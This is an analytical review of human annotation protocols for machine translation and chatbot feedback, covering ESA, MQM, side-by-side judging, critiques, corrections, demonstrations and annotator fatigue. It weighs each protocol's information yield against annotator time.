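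The evidence on consistency is weaker. Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA had higher agreement than MQM on every measure, but their table shows a lower rank correlation for ESA when the same annotators repeated the task (0.149 against 0.207). ESA's linear correlation was higher. These results could both be true if annotators consistently gave terrible translations low scores but ranked the many good ones differently each time. On both measures, ESA annotators also agreed less with themselves than with a different group, which is harder to explain. Annotators usually agree more with themselves, so one of the figures may be wrong.

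The comparison between different annotators also favours ESA. The two ESA groups used the same software within one study, whereas the MQM rerun was compared with WMT's original annotations, which came from different software and contained six times as many marks as the rerun. The experiment therefore supports ESA as a cheaper way to rank systems, but not as a more consistent one.

Dropping the categories was sensible because the MQM annotators spent time on labels that they rarely chose again in a repeat session. Only 29% of their marks overlapped at all with a mark from the other session, and only 8.4% also matched in severity and subcategory.

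### Why the final score beats the marks

ESA provides two scores for each segment, the annotator's own and one that researchers can compute from the error marks with the MQM formula. The annotator's score correlated more strongly with WMT's MQM scores, at 0.227 against 0.170 in the first run and 0.250 against 0.236 in the second. It also ranked the systems more accurately.

The formula's weights do not explain the advantage of the annotators' own scores. The weights that best reproduced those scores counted a major error as 4.8 times a minor one, almost the same as the formula's 5. Ties are a likelier cause. Annotators in the first run made 0.45 marks per segment, so at least 55% of segments had no marks, and the formula gives all of those a perfect score. With the slider, annotators could still distinguish an awkward translation from an elegant one. The second group made 1.00 marks per segment,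 and the annotator's score had a much smaller advantage there, as we would expect if ties were the cause.

The planted errors also suggest that annotators often notice a problem and lower the score without marking anything. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA annotators marked only 56% of these errors, but scored the damaged version below the original 86% of the time.

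The formula can also count one mistake twice. In a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension", the translator used a verb for entering data. Correcting it would also change the auxiliary verb, so the annotator marked both words but still gave the sentence 70%. Because the formula adds up errors, a text twice as long with the same density of errors loses twice as many points.

### Does marking errors first improve the score?

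Kocmi and colleagues argue that marking errors prepares annotators to score, because they have just found the errors and can still see them on the screen. WMT's organisers now give the same reason for using ESA. To test this claim, researchers would need the same annotators to score some translations after marking them and others without marking. Kocmi and colleagues instead took their plain scores from WMT's earlier DA campaign, which used other annotators.

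Those plain scores correlated at 0.209 with WMT's MQM scores, slightly below ESA's 0.227 and 0.250 and above the MQM rerun's 0.189. ESA's small advantage may come from using MQM as the standard. MQM scores are counts of errors, and people who have just looked for errors will probably give scores closer to such a count, whether or not their scores measure quality better.

The researchers had no times for the plain scores, so we can't calculate from this study which protocol yields more information per hour. But the correlations give a rough break-even point. When correlations are this low, information grows roughly with their square, so a plain score carried about 70% to 85% as much information about the MQM score as an ESA score did. Marking errors is therefore worth the time only if a plain score takes at least 70% to 85% as long as an ESA score. It would not be worth it if marking doubled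 the time, as it roughly did for most of the annotators in Zaidan and colleagues' film-review experiment. It clearly would be if marking added only 9%, as in CH-Wang and colleagues' study of long answers.

This calculation covers only random error. DA also ranked whole systems less accurately than ESA did. It put the human translation in the second group of systems, whereas WMT's MQM put it clearly first. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that DA annotators react more to fluency and style. If so, collecting more plain scores would not remove the bias. However, the assumption that the human translation should rank first has become doubtful. In the 2025 competition, it was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

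### Two translations side by side

Song and colleagues came closer to testing error marking by itself, because the same three professionals judged each translation under all three protocols. In ordinary MQM, they marked errors in one translation at a time. In side-by-side MQM, they marked errors in two translations on the same screen. In the third protocol, they only said which of the two was better, on a five-point scale. The researchers chose ten pairs of systems of similar quality, five for Chinese to English and five for English to German.

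| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Comparison only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, English–German | 45% | 79% | |
| System pairs with a significant difference (p < 0.05) | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

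Annotators treated the same error in two systems' outputs much more consistently when they saw the translations side by side. When they saw one translation at a time, they often penalised an error in one system's output and overlooked it in the other's. Consistency also rose for systems that had not appeared side by side, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Practice may explain some of this increase, since the annotators did ordinary MQM in 2023 and the other two protocols in 2024.

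Marking errors added little to the ranking of systems. The three protocols put nine of the ten pairs in the same order, and the exception was a near-tie in the plain comparisons. In Song and colleagues' significance tests, plain comparisons separated more pairs of systems than either form of MQM, although they say comparisons are worse at capturing subtle differences because they produce more ties. They also estimate that comparisons cost about a third less. For ranking two similar systems, they probably learned more from an hour of comparisons than from an hour of error marking. But a significant difference isn't necessarily correct, and no protocol in the study combined side-by-side marking with a final verdict from the annotator.

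*Contrastive ESA* fills part of that gap, since its annotators mark errors in several translations and then score each one. Showing three translations at once cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. If that difference reflects random error, the error variance fell by 28% and the time by 31%, so each hour yielded about twice the precision. However, the ranking of systems hardly became more stable for a given number of segments. Annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may have come from a less thorough search.

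When translations were scored side by side, a strong one lowered the scores of those shown beside it by about half a point out of 100, much less than most differences between systems. WMT (2026) has since adopted contrastive ESA for its own competition. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the resulting release contains 561,481 error spans, none with a category, marked by 383 annotators in 102,060 items.

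### The same protocol with different annotators

Different groups of annotators can produce very different data under the same protocol. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had their own evaluators repeat ESA on eight sets of English-to-Russian translations from WMT24. Thirteen professional translators then judged the same texts with a more detailed protocol called RATE, which has ten main error categories, five severity levels, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

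| | WMT24's ESA | Repeat of ESA | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 s | 148 s | 379 s |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups of systems that the scores could tell apart | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol. The number of groups rose from two to six with almost the same instructions, which supports this conclusion. Moving from ESA to RATE took two and a half times the work and added only one group, even though the annotators were also better qualified.

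But the table compares equal numbers of segments, not equal hours. At the speeds shown, WMT's annotators could have judged more than four times as many segments in the time the repeat took, which would have halved the random error in each system's average. Whether that would have produced six groups is unknown. The 34 seconds may also be wrong for these annotators. It matches the figure for English to German in Kocmi and colleagues' study, which Popov and colleagues cite when they criticise short annotation times, and Popov and colleagues don't break it down by type of text as they do the other two times.

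More time doesn't guarantee better agreement either. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists the time and agreement for each language pair that used ESA. English-to-Chinese annotators spent 96 seconds per segment, and their scores correlated at 0.23 with one another. English-to-Arabic annotators spent 40 seconds and reached 0.96. Over the 12 language pairs with an agreement figure, the correlation between time and agreement is −0.16, which is practically none. The groups differed in other ways, however, with 39 annotators for Chinese and three for Arabic. Agreement also looks higher when some of the translations are very bad.

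Even skilled annotators miss many translation errors in one pass. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professionals who reviewed their own annotations added 30% to 41% more error marks.

### What carries over to open-ended answers

Annotators can check each sentence of a translation against the source text, but answers to the question about the rusty pan have no such text. An annotator can spot the overnight soak as an error only by knowing about rust or looking it up, and whether the history of cast iron is an error depends on the reader.

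The finding about final scores should carry over to chatbot answers, where it is probably more important. An answer can be free of errors and still be dull or badly organised, and error marks would not show this. This happens even in translation. Literary texts received the highest scores in the 2025 competition, and the organisers suspect that annotators who look for errors give high scores to translations that are technically correct but lose the author's voice. Developers who collect spans should therefore also ask for an overall verdict.

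The time saved by side-by-side work will mostly disappear when annotators judge chatbot answers. An annotator who judges three translations separately reads six texts, because the source is read three times. Judging them together means reading four, a third less, which is close to the 31% that *Contrastive ESA* measured. Chatbot prompts are usually much shorter than the answers, so avoiding rereading them saves little. For the two 400-word answers about the pan, whose prompt has 19 words, it saves about 2% of the reading. The gain in fairness may shrink too, since two translations of a sentence often share an error, while two free-form answers may have little in common.

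Annotators' skill probably matters at least as much without a source text, because errors are harder to find. Annotation times from translation are a poor guide here, because thirty seconds may be enough to check a paragraph against the original but not to verify advice about an unfamiliar subject. The best evidence for span annotation on chatbot answers has the same limitation, because CH-Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used questions that came with a source document.

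## Do written critiques, corrections and demonstrations repay the extra time?

A mark on the soaking step in answer A doesn't show what the annotator would have written instead. Annotators can supply that by writing a critique, correcting the answer, or writing a whole answer themselves (a demonstration). All three involve typing, which is slow. The table gives rough times for the pan example, based on the reading speed that de Langis and colleagues measured (315 milliseconds per word) and an assumed typing speed of 40 words a minute.

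| Task | Reading | Typing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare A and B | 252 s | 0 s | 252 s |
| Write a 75-word critique of A | 126 s | 113 s | 239 s |
| Replace the soaking step in A with a 12-word sentence | 126 s | 18 s | 144 s |
| Write a new 400-word answer | 6 s | 600 s | 606 s |

Replacing one sentence takes less time than comparing two answers, because the annotator reads only one. A critique takes about as long as the comparison, and a demonstration takes 2.4 times as long. These are lower limits, since they leave out the time annotators spend thinking and looking things up.

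### Written critiques

A critique can state a general rule. For example, "A night in water will rust the pan again" applies to any answer about cast iron, whereas a choice between two answers doesn't show which of their many differences mattered. Training on a critique usually requires a language model to turn it into a better answer first.

In an early study of this method, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer and colleagues (2022) brought GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarising text with only 100 pieces of written feedback. At five minutes each, writing them would take about one working day.

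A larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), did not reproduce the result. The model beat human-written summaries 19.6% of the time after training on 100 of its own summaries that it had revised using feedback. Training on its unrevised summaries gave the same figure. The first study used an easier test, with lower-quality human summaries extracted automatically from Reddit. Its researchers also wrote the feedback themselves, while many annotators wrote it for the second study.

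The follow-up also had the model revise its summaries without any feedback, a control missing from CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment. Revisions with feedback won 63.9% of the time and revisions without it won 59.4%. The 4.5-point gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it could be due to chance.

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques from more than 7,000 annotators. Three to five people each wrote a critique of 50 to 250 words on every chatbot answer, starting with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The researchers kept the three critiques whose verdicts agreed most, and other annotators edited the answer to follow them. The final dataset has critiques of 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

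Wang and colleagues trained one model to write critiques and another to edit answers, then used the pair to improve a third model's answers. AI judges scored the results.

| System | AlpacaEval (easy prompts) | MT Bench (medium) | Arena Hard (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| The same model criticises and edits its own answers | 64.6 | 9.11 | 84.6 |
| Trained editor, no critiques | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
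| Trained editor and trained critic | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning for the editor | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 |

The researchers conclude that critiques help on hard prompts but not on easy ones. That is plausible, because there is more to get wrong on a hard prompt, but the evidence is weak. Critiques raised the trained editor's score on Arena Hard by 1.9 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.1. The 3-point loss on AlpacaEval is also within its margin of error.

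This test also can't show whether paying people to write the critiques was worthwhile, because the editor without critiques learned from the same human edits, which people made after reading the critiques. In a fairer test, a second group would edit answers without critiques, and the money saved would pay for more edits.

Human judges compared 44 of the original answers with answers from a much larger version of the system, which generated several drafts and many critiques for each prompt. They preferred the new answer 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the rest about equal. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven by chance about one time in eleven.

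### Written reasons alongside labels

If annotators are already making comparisons and ticking boxes, a written reason may add little. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected all three for messages that AI agents write on a user's behalf. In one scenario, an aid worker asks for an email listing the households that need extra rations. One version has only the names, registration numbers and family sizes, while the other adds the families' medical notes. Annotators ticked boxes to mark whether each message leaked private information or omitted something useful, chose the better message, and explained their choice in at least 12 words, plus another six for each box they ticked.

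The dataset has 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs. Annotators earned £10 an hour and saw a warning if they saved an item in under 90 seconds, so an item that took exactly 90 seconds would cost 25p. Typing an 18-word reason takes about 27 of those seconds. If the labels alone would have taken the other 63 seconds, the written reasons have to add 43% more information to match the information per hour from labels alone.

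Kappa was 0.61 for the choice of message, higher than for most comparisons of chatbot answers. This is probably because of how the researchers selected the pairs and helped the annotators, not because people think harder when they have to explain themselves. The researchers kept only pairs in which three AI judges agreed that at least one message leaked and most of them agreed on the better message. Annotators also saw warnings about contradictory answers and could revise their choices after reading an AI-written list of differences.

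The written explanations did help with quality control, because they gave the researchers something to check that a plain comparison lacks. An AI model checked whether each explanation referred to specific content in the messages, and the researchers reviewed and removed annotators who often wrote poor ones.

Tamber and colleagues also used the annotations to train agents, and compared two sources of reward. One was an AI judge that was given all the annotations for the same scenario, including the written reasons. The other was a reward model trained on the preferences and the leak labels. Agents trained with the AI judge wrote more "clean" messages, which neither leaked nor omitted anything. Their rate was 1.5 to 9.7 percentage points higher, depending on the base model.

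But the reward model was not trained on the omission labels either, and this alone may explain much of the gap. With Nemotron-3-Nano-4B as the base model, the two trained agents leaked almost equally often (28.6% with the full annotations and 27.8% with the reward model), but the agent trained with the full annotations had a lower omission rate (51.2% versus 62.4%). To isolate the effect of the written reasons, researchers would have to give the same judge the same annotations with the reasons deleted.

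### Corrections

When an annotator corrects answer A, the learner gets two versions that differ only in the soaking step, whereas A and B differ in hundreds of words. The label marking the corrected version as better carries almost no information, because a careful editor nearly always improves the text. The correction is useful because it supplies the new wording and shows that everything else could stay.

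Among the studies so far, only Wu and colleagues timed corrections, and their annotators could rank four answers in the time it took to mark and rewrite one. Such a ranking provides as much information as about 3.8 independent comparisons, so a marked and rewritten answer must provide at least that much to justify the time.

The edits in *HelpSteer3* required still more work. Each edited answer needed three to five critics and then an editor, so four to six people read it. The same amount of reading would be enough for two or three comparisons. Corrections also suit only some answers. Wang and colleagues excluded answers that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve. They also excluded those that most had called not helpful, because these needed complete rewriting, which takes about as much work as writing a demonstration.

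Editors also took shortcuts early in the project, when many ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. The researchers suspect that deleting text was easier than writing it. The dataset includes 3,274 answers with both a bad edit and a later good one, so the project paid to have them edited twice.

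### Labels on each step

Locating the mistake matters especially in mathematical solutions, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on human labels for the individual steps of a model's solutions. This reward model was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

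If half of all solutions are correct and the first mistake in the others is equally likely to be at any of 15 steps, a label for whether a solution is correct provides 1 bit, and a label for the first wrong step, if any, provides 2.95 bits. However, a computer can check the final answer against a known one, so the first bit takes no annotator time. The experiment therefore shows that people's labels can improve on an automatic check, but it doesn't show that step labels are a better use of their time than comparisons.

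For open-ended answers, there is usually no signal of quality available without human effort, so the case for labelling steps is the same as for annotating spans. Labelling a mathematical step may take longer than marking a faulty passage, because a step can look odd and still be valid.

### Demonstrations, and a proof in favour of comparisons

A demonstration shows the learner an answer that the annotator considers good, which a comparison between two bad answers can't do. In theory, the demonstration also implies that the annotator prefers this answer to every other one they could have written.

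Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, nevertheless prove that unlimited comparisons narrow down the possible reward functions more than unlimited demonstrations or corrections do. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as correctness and friendliness, and that people never make mistakes. Each piece of feedback then rules out some of the possible weights w through inequalities of the form

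$$w^\top\left(\Phi(\text{better}) - \Phi(\text{worse})\right) \ge 0$$

where Φ lists how much of each feature a behaviour has. A correction gives one such inequality, between the improved version and the original. A demonstration gives many, because the demonstrated behaviour is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. Someone who has made every possible comparison has already supplied all of these. They have also supplied some that demonstrations can't, such as which of two bad options is worse. Extra inequalities can only shrink the set of possible weights, and the set becomes strictly smaller as long as at least one of them doesn't follow from the rest.

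For chatbots, comparisons mostly lose their advantage over corrections. In the proof, corrections can relate any two behaviours with the same starting point, and comparisons reveal more only because they can also relate behaviours with different starting points. A chatbot's starting point is the prompt, and developers mostly compare answers to the same prompt. Under the proof's assumptions, these comparisons reveal exactly as much as corrections.

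The proof also doesn't account for the time each answer takes, because it assumes that the learner already has every possible answer. Comparing every pair of 1,000 possible replies to a prompt would take 499,500 judgments, while a demonstration requires writing one reply.

The order changed with small budgets. In a small grid world with two features, Larian and colleagues gave the learner between 1 and 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback of each kind. At every budget, demonstrations left the fewest reward functions still consistent with the feedback. A single demonstration ruled out most of the alternatives, and comparisons came close to that only after 15 to 20 queries. On this task, a demonstration would be the better use of time unless it took roughly 15 times as long as a comparison.

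That ratio is unlikely to apply to chatbots. The grid world has only a few possible moves at each step, so the learner can list every move the expert rejected. Someone who writes a 400-word answer hasn't considered and rejected every other possible text, and many annotators write worse answers than a current model does. A learner that treated such a demonstration as the best possible answer would draw false conclusions.

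Comparing random pairs can also waste time. In another set of grid worlds, where the agent had to avoid lava, stopping the agent partway worked better than comparing random pairs of routes, because in most pairs the agent touched the same amount of lava on both routes.

### Six kinds of feedback with 10,000 items each

Comparisons had no general advantage in the ten simulated control tasks of Metz and colleagues either, even when the feedback contained no errors.

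A reward model could also be useful without resembling the true reward. The models trained on corrections and demonstrations correlated less with the true reward than the others, because that feedback came from an expert agent's behaviour rather than directly from the reward. Demonstrations still produced nearly expert behaviour in a simulated humanoid task.

The researchers then added noise. Reward models trained on descriptions were the most stable, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Models trained on demonstrations were also less affected, although their correlation was lower to begin with. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise stopped the model from relying too heavily on nearly identical pairs.

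These results don't compare equal amounts of work, because every kind of feedback had 10,000 items. If a person needs 10 seconds to rate a clip and a minute to demonstrate a better one, 10,000 ratings take about 28 hours and 10,000 demonstrations take about 167. For equal time, the 10,000 ratings should be compared with about 1,700 demonstrations. The simulation also used similar noise levels for every kind of feedback, but people may make larger errors in some tasks than in others.

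### How demanding the tasks feel

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested how people experience these tasks. Half of their 144 participants trained a simulated lunar lander, and half worked on one-word image captions. Everyone gave four kinds of feedback: a demonstration (flying the lander or typing a caption), a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a comparison, and a mark showing the best part of a flight or the part of an image that best justified its caption.

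| Measure | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort, by participants' own ratings | Marking hardest; comparisons harder than thumbs | Marking hardest |
| Response time | Marking slowest, then comparisons | Marking slowest |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrations and thumbs than for comparisons and marking | Highest for demonstrations, then thumbs |
| Order of preference | Demonstration, comparison, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, comparison, demonstration, marking |

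The differences in response time were statistically significant (F(3, 213) = 28.79 for the lander task and 166.29 for captions, both p < 0.001). Participants also found marking the most frustrating and the hardest to use in both tasks.

A second measure of effort did not match participants' ratings. While they worked, they had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and slower reactions were supposed to indicate a heavier mental load. In the caption task, they reacted fastest while marking, which they had rated the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slower tasks may have given people more chances to notice the circle.

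Demonstrations did well here partly because they were short. Flying the lander once took less time than watching two recorded flights and choosing between them, and a caption was a single word. Writing 400 words about cast iron is much more work than reading two answers. The poor result for marking may carry over better, since it suggests annotators can find span annotation tiring even when it adds little time. But participants answered only five questions of each kind, far fewer than an annotator would answer in a working day.

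## When do annotators tire or stop answering carefully?

An annotator on a long project may judge hundreds of items a week, and an hour of their work yields much less information if they have stopped reading carefully. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades, because people answering questionnaires also get tired and bored.

### Four steps, and how people skip them

Answering a question carefully takes four steps. People work out what the question means, search their memory for relevant facts, combine those facts into a judgement, and match the judgement to one of the available answers. Annotators do the same, except that they mostly search the text in front of them. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that people who find this too much effort satisfice. In weak satisficing, they go through all four steps but less thoroughly, such as by taking the first option that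 seems acceptable. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and the judgement and pick something that will look reasonable.

Krosnick named three causes, which Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, summarise as task difficulty, ability and motivation. People satisfice more when the task is hard, when they are less able to do it and when they don't care much about the result. The shortcuts depend on the protocol:

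| Protocol | Weak satisficing | Strong satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Stop reading once one answer seems good enough | Click at random, or always on the left |
| Rating | Score the first impression | Give everything a 4 |
| Span annotation | Mark the faults that stand out, then stop | Mark nothing |
| Written critique | Comment only on the opening | Write "could be clearer" every time |

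Krosnick's theory predicts more satisficing on each item in rich protocols, because they are harder. But annotators repeat simple protocols more often in an hour, and the boredom lowers their motivation. The theory doesn't give the size of either effect, so we can't use it to determine which kind of protocol loses more information per hour.

Comparisons and span annotations seem to fail differently when annotators stop answering carefully. A random click in a comparison is wrong half the time, but the errors favour neither answer, so they average out over many annotators. Missing spans all make a text look better than it is. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators skip more words towards the ends of answers, so missing spans are probably most common there, and hiring more annotators with the same habit won't recover them.

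Missed errors do the most harm when the training method treats unmarked text as error-free, as Wu and colleagues' method does. If an answer has five faulty sentences and the annotator stops after marking two, the other three are wrongly labeled error-free.

### Longer surveys

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, tested whether people answer worse as a survey goes on. They put blocks of related questions in a web survey in random order, so the same question came early for some people and late for others. This let them separate the effect of position from the effect of content. Later answers were faster, shorter and more uniform. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) note that people also skipped more questions near the end.

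Practice could explain the faster answers, but it is less likely to explain the shorter answers to open questions and the rows of similar ratings, which look more like lost effort. If annotators behave the same way, their written critiques will get shorter over a session.

Hanson and colleagues ran a larger experiment with the European Social Survey, a questionnaire about attitudes and values. In 2021 they invited 4,000 Austrian households to fill it in online or on paper. Half received the full version of 274 questions and were told it would take 50 minutes. The other half received 182 questions and were told it would take 35 minutes. Both versions took about ten minutes longer than announced.

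| | Longer version | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 33.6% | 37.8% |
| Online respondents who gave up partway | 12% | 13% |
| Questions skipped, out of 121 in both versions | 3.38 | 3.20 |
| Relative variation among 21 ratings in the final section | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between two statements that should conflict | −0.64 | −0.58 |

Only the difference in response rate was statistically significant. People given the longer version reached the final section after up to 92 extra questions but varied their ratings just as much. Since the response rate fell by only four points, the longer version collected about a third more answers per invited household.

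Both results can be right. Galesic and Bosnjak compared early questions with late ones, whereas Hanson and colleagues compared people who were all near the end of a long survey. If people tire in the first half hour but not much after that, another 15 minutes will make little difference. The Austrian respondents also had good reasons to make an effort. They received €5 in advance and a voucher for €10 or €25 afterwards, and people unwilling to take a 50-minute survey could decline the invitation.

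Other experiments on length have produced conflicting results. Hanson and colleagues cite one in which people left 10% of a 24-page paper questionnaire blank and 6% of a 15-page one, although the two versions contained different questions. The *Final report of the CATI experiment* describes three telephone versions of the European Social Survey: one took an hour, one took 45 minutes, and one was split into two halves. Length affected data quality in some comparisons, but not consistently across countries. We can't infer much from these surveys about the sixth hour of an annotator's shift, since even the longest took about an hour.

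### Learning to say that nothing is wrong

People can also save effort by giving whichever answer avoids further questions. Suppose a survey asks whether you bought a coat last month and, if so, what it cost, where you bought it and who it was for. Then it asks the same about shoes, and then about hats. By the time it gets to hats, you know that a "yes" brings three more questions, so you may falsely answer "no". Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting.

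To measure how often people say "no" to avoid follow-up questions, researchers give one group the follow-ups straight after each "yes". Another group answers all the yes-or-no questions before seeing any follow-ups. If the first group says "yes" less often, the gap is an estimate of how many purchases people concealed. Hanson and colleagues list this behaviour and the decline towards the end of a survey as the two reasons why researchers suspect that longer surveys produce more errors.

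Span annotation with required reasons works the same way, because every mark is a "yes" that leads to more work. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators ticked about four boxes per marked passage. In *PrivacyAlign*, each problem that annotators ticked added six words to the minimum length of their explanation, or about nine seconds of typing. Someone who wasn't sure whether a detail counted as a leak could save those nine seconds by leaving the box empty.

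The two-group test would work here too. One group would give a reason immediately after each mark, and the other would mark a whole batch before learning that reasons were required. Developers could also reduce the temptation to skip marks by asking for reasons on a random quarter of them, or by requiring a sentence from annotators who mark nothing. The second option would reduce the temptation more but add time on good answers.

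### Order effects

Careful annotators are also influenced by what they have just seen. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) checked whether each label in three crowdsourced datasets was correlated with the labels before it, and found that a poor item could raise or lower the score of the next one. Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that judgements changed with the order of the items. One annotator who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several very subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise would have.

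*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Good and bad items received similar scores when they appeared early in the sequence. When they appeared later, the two worst items scored lower and the best item scored slightly higher. The researchers suggest that workers rate cautiously at first because they expect more extreme items to come.

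If so, the first few ratings carry less information than later ones, the opposite of what fatigue would cause. Comparisons should be less affected because annotators always have a second answer to judge against. A few practice items that don't count would help with ratings. Giving each annotator a different random order also turns most sequence effects into noise that averages out. If everyone sees the same order, these effects become a shared bias, which may even raise agreement between annotators.

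### Seven batches of tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent record of annotators at work over several weeks. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500, and the software recorded the time of every label.

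Kappa, calculated on the assumption that guessers use every label equally often, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, mainly because of two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "autopilot" labelling.

The run lengths are weak evidence of that, though. If tweets arrive in random order and an annotator uses label i on a share p_i of them, the average run length is about

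$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

In the final dataset, 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so careful labelling would produce runs of the same label averaging about 1.6 tweets. A batch with 10% positive, 35% negative and 55% neutral tweets would produce runs of about 1.8. The longer runs could therefore reflect a change in the tweets, or in how the students distinguished negative from neutral. *Valid vs. Invalid straightlining* makes a similar point about surveys, where researchers often discard people who give the same answer to every question in a group. Better questions can increase the number of such people, because people with consistent opinions also give identical answers.

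Speed is a poor sign of carelessness too. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. But labelling sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after the speed had levelled off. The students had probably become quicker with practice. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

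The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the drop in agreement to tests and deadlines, which spread the later batches over more days and let the students' standards drift apart. That may be part of the reason, but a kappa of 0.98 is suspiciously high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. Three students reached the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, so they were probably working side by side and may have discussed their answers, even though the software hid their labels from one another. If so, some of the apparent decline came from inflated early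 agreement rather than fatigue.

Even if carelessness caused the whole decline, the later hours were still useful. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two labels are equally common and annotators make independent errors. Two annotators who are each right with probability a then have a kappa of (2a − 1)², so a fall from 0.92 to 0.60 means that accuracy dropped from 98% to 89%. Each label then carries 0.49 bits instead of 0.86. An early hour, at 20 seconds per label, yields about 155 bits, and a late hour, at 9 seconds, yields about 196, so the speed gained through practice more than made up for the lost accuracy. Practice would help much less when comparing two 400-word answers, because most of that time goes on reading.

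### Fatigue figures that don't hold up

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) appears to compare fatigue directly under simple and rich protocols. In the richest of three protocols, annotators used sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each of two answers. Du reports that quality fell by 0.03 an hour with the sliders, 0.06 with a five-point scale and 0.08 with a plain choice.

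These figures are not reliable enough to use. Du never defines the decline in quality and gives no margins of error. Each protocol had its own group of only five annotators, so the gaps may reflect who was in which group. The group that set four sliders took 38 seconds per item, while the group that made a single choice took 45. Setting four sliders is unlikely to be quicker than clicking once, so the difference more likely comes from the people in each group. In Zaidan and colleagues' film-review experiment, one annotator took more than three times as long as another on the same simple task.

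A proper test would have the same annotators use both protocols on different days, in random order, and would measure their accuracy every hour on items with known answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues for auditing preference labels for such changes within one person's work, since most research on annotator bias compares different people. It warns that a reward model could learn the effects of a rater's changing state and pass them on to the chatbot.

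### What carelessness costs in bits

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe carelessness with a single number, the commitment rate η. An annotator judges a share η of the items with care and flips a coin on the rest. If their careful verdicts are right with probability a, their overall accuracy is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The commitment rate shrinks the margin above 50%, and information grows roughly with the square of that margin. Information per comparison therefore falls roughly with η². For an annotator whose careful verdicts are right 80% of the time:

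| Commitment rate | Overall accuracy | Bits per comparison | Comparisons needed to match 100 careful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.28 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 77% | 0.22 | 125 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 0.13 | 212 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.07 | 422 |

At a commitment rate of 0.7, more than half the information is lost although only 30% of the verdicts are random. The random verdicts aren't marked, so the learner has to give all of them less weight. Removing exactly the random ones would keep 70% of the 0.28 bits, or about 0.19, compared with 0.13 without filtering. Even a crude filter could recover some of that difference, for example by dropping verdicts from anyone who compares 800 words in five seconds, which is too fast to have read them.

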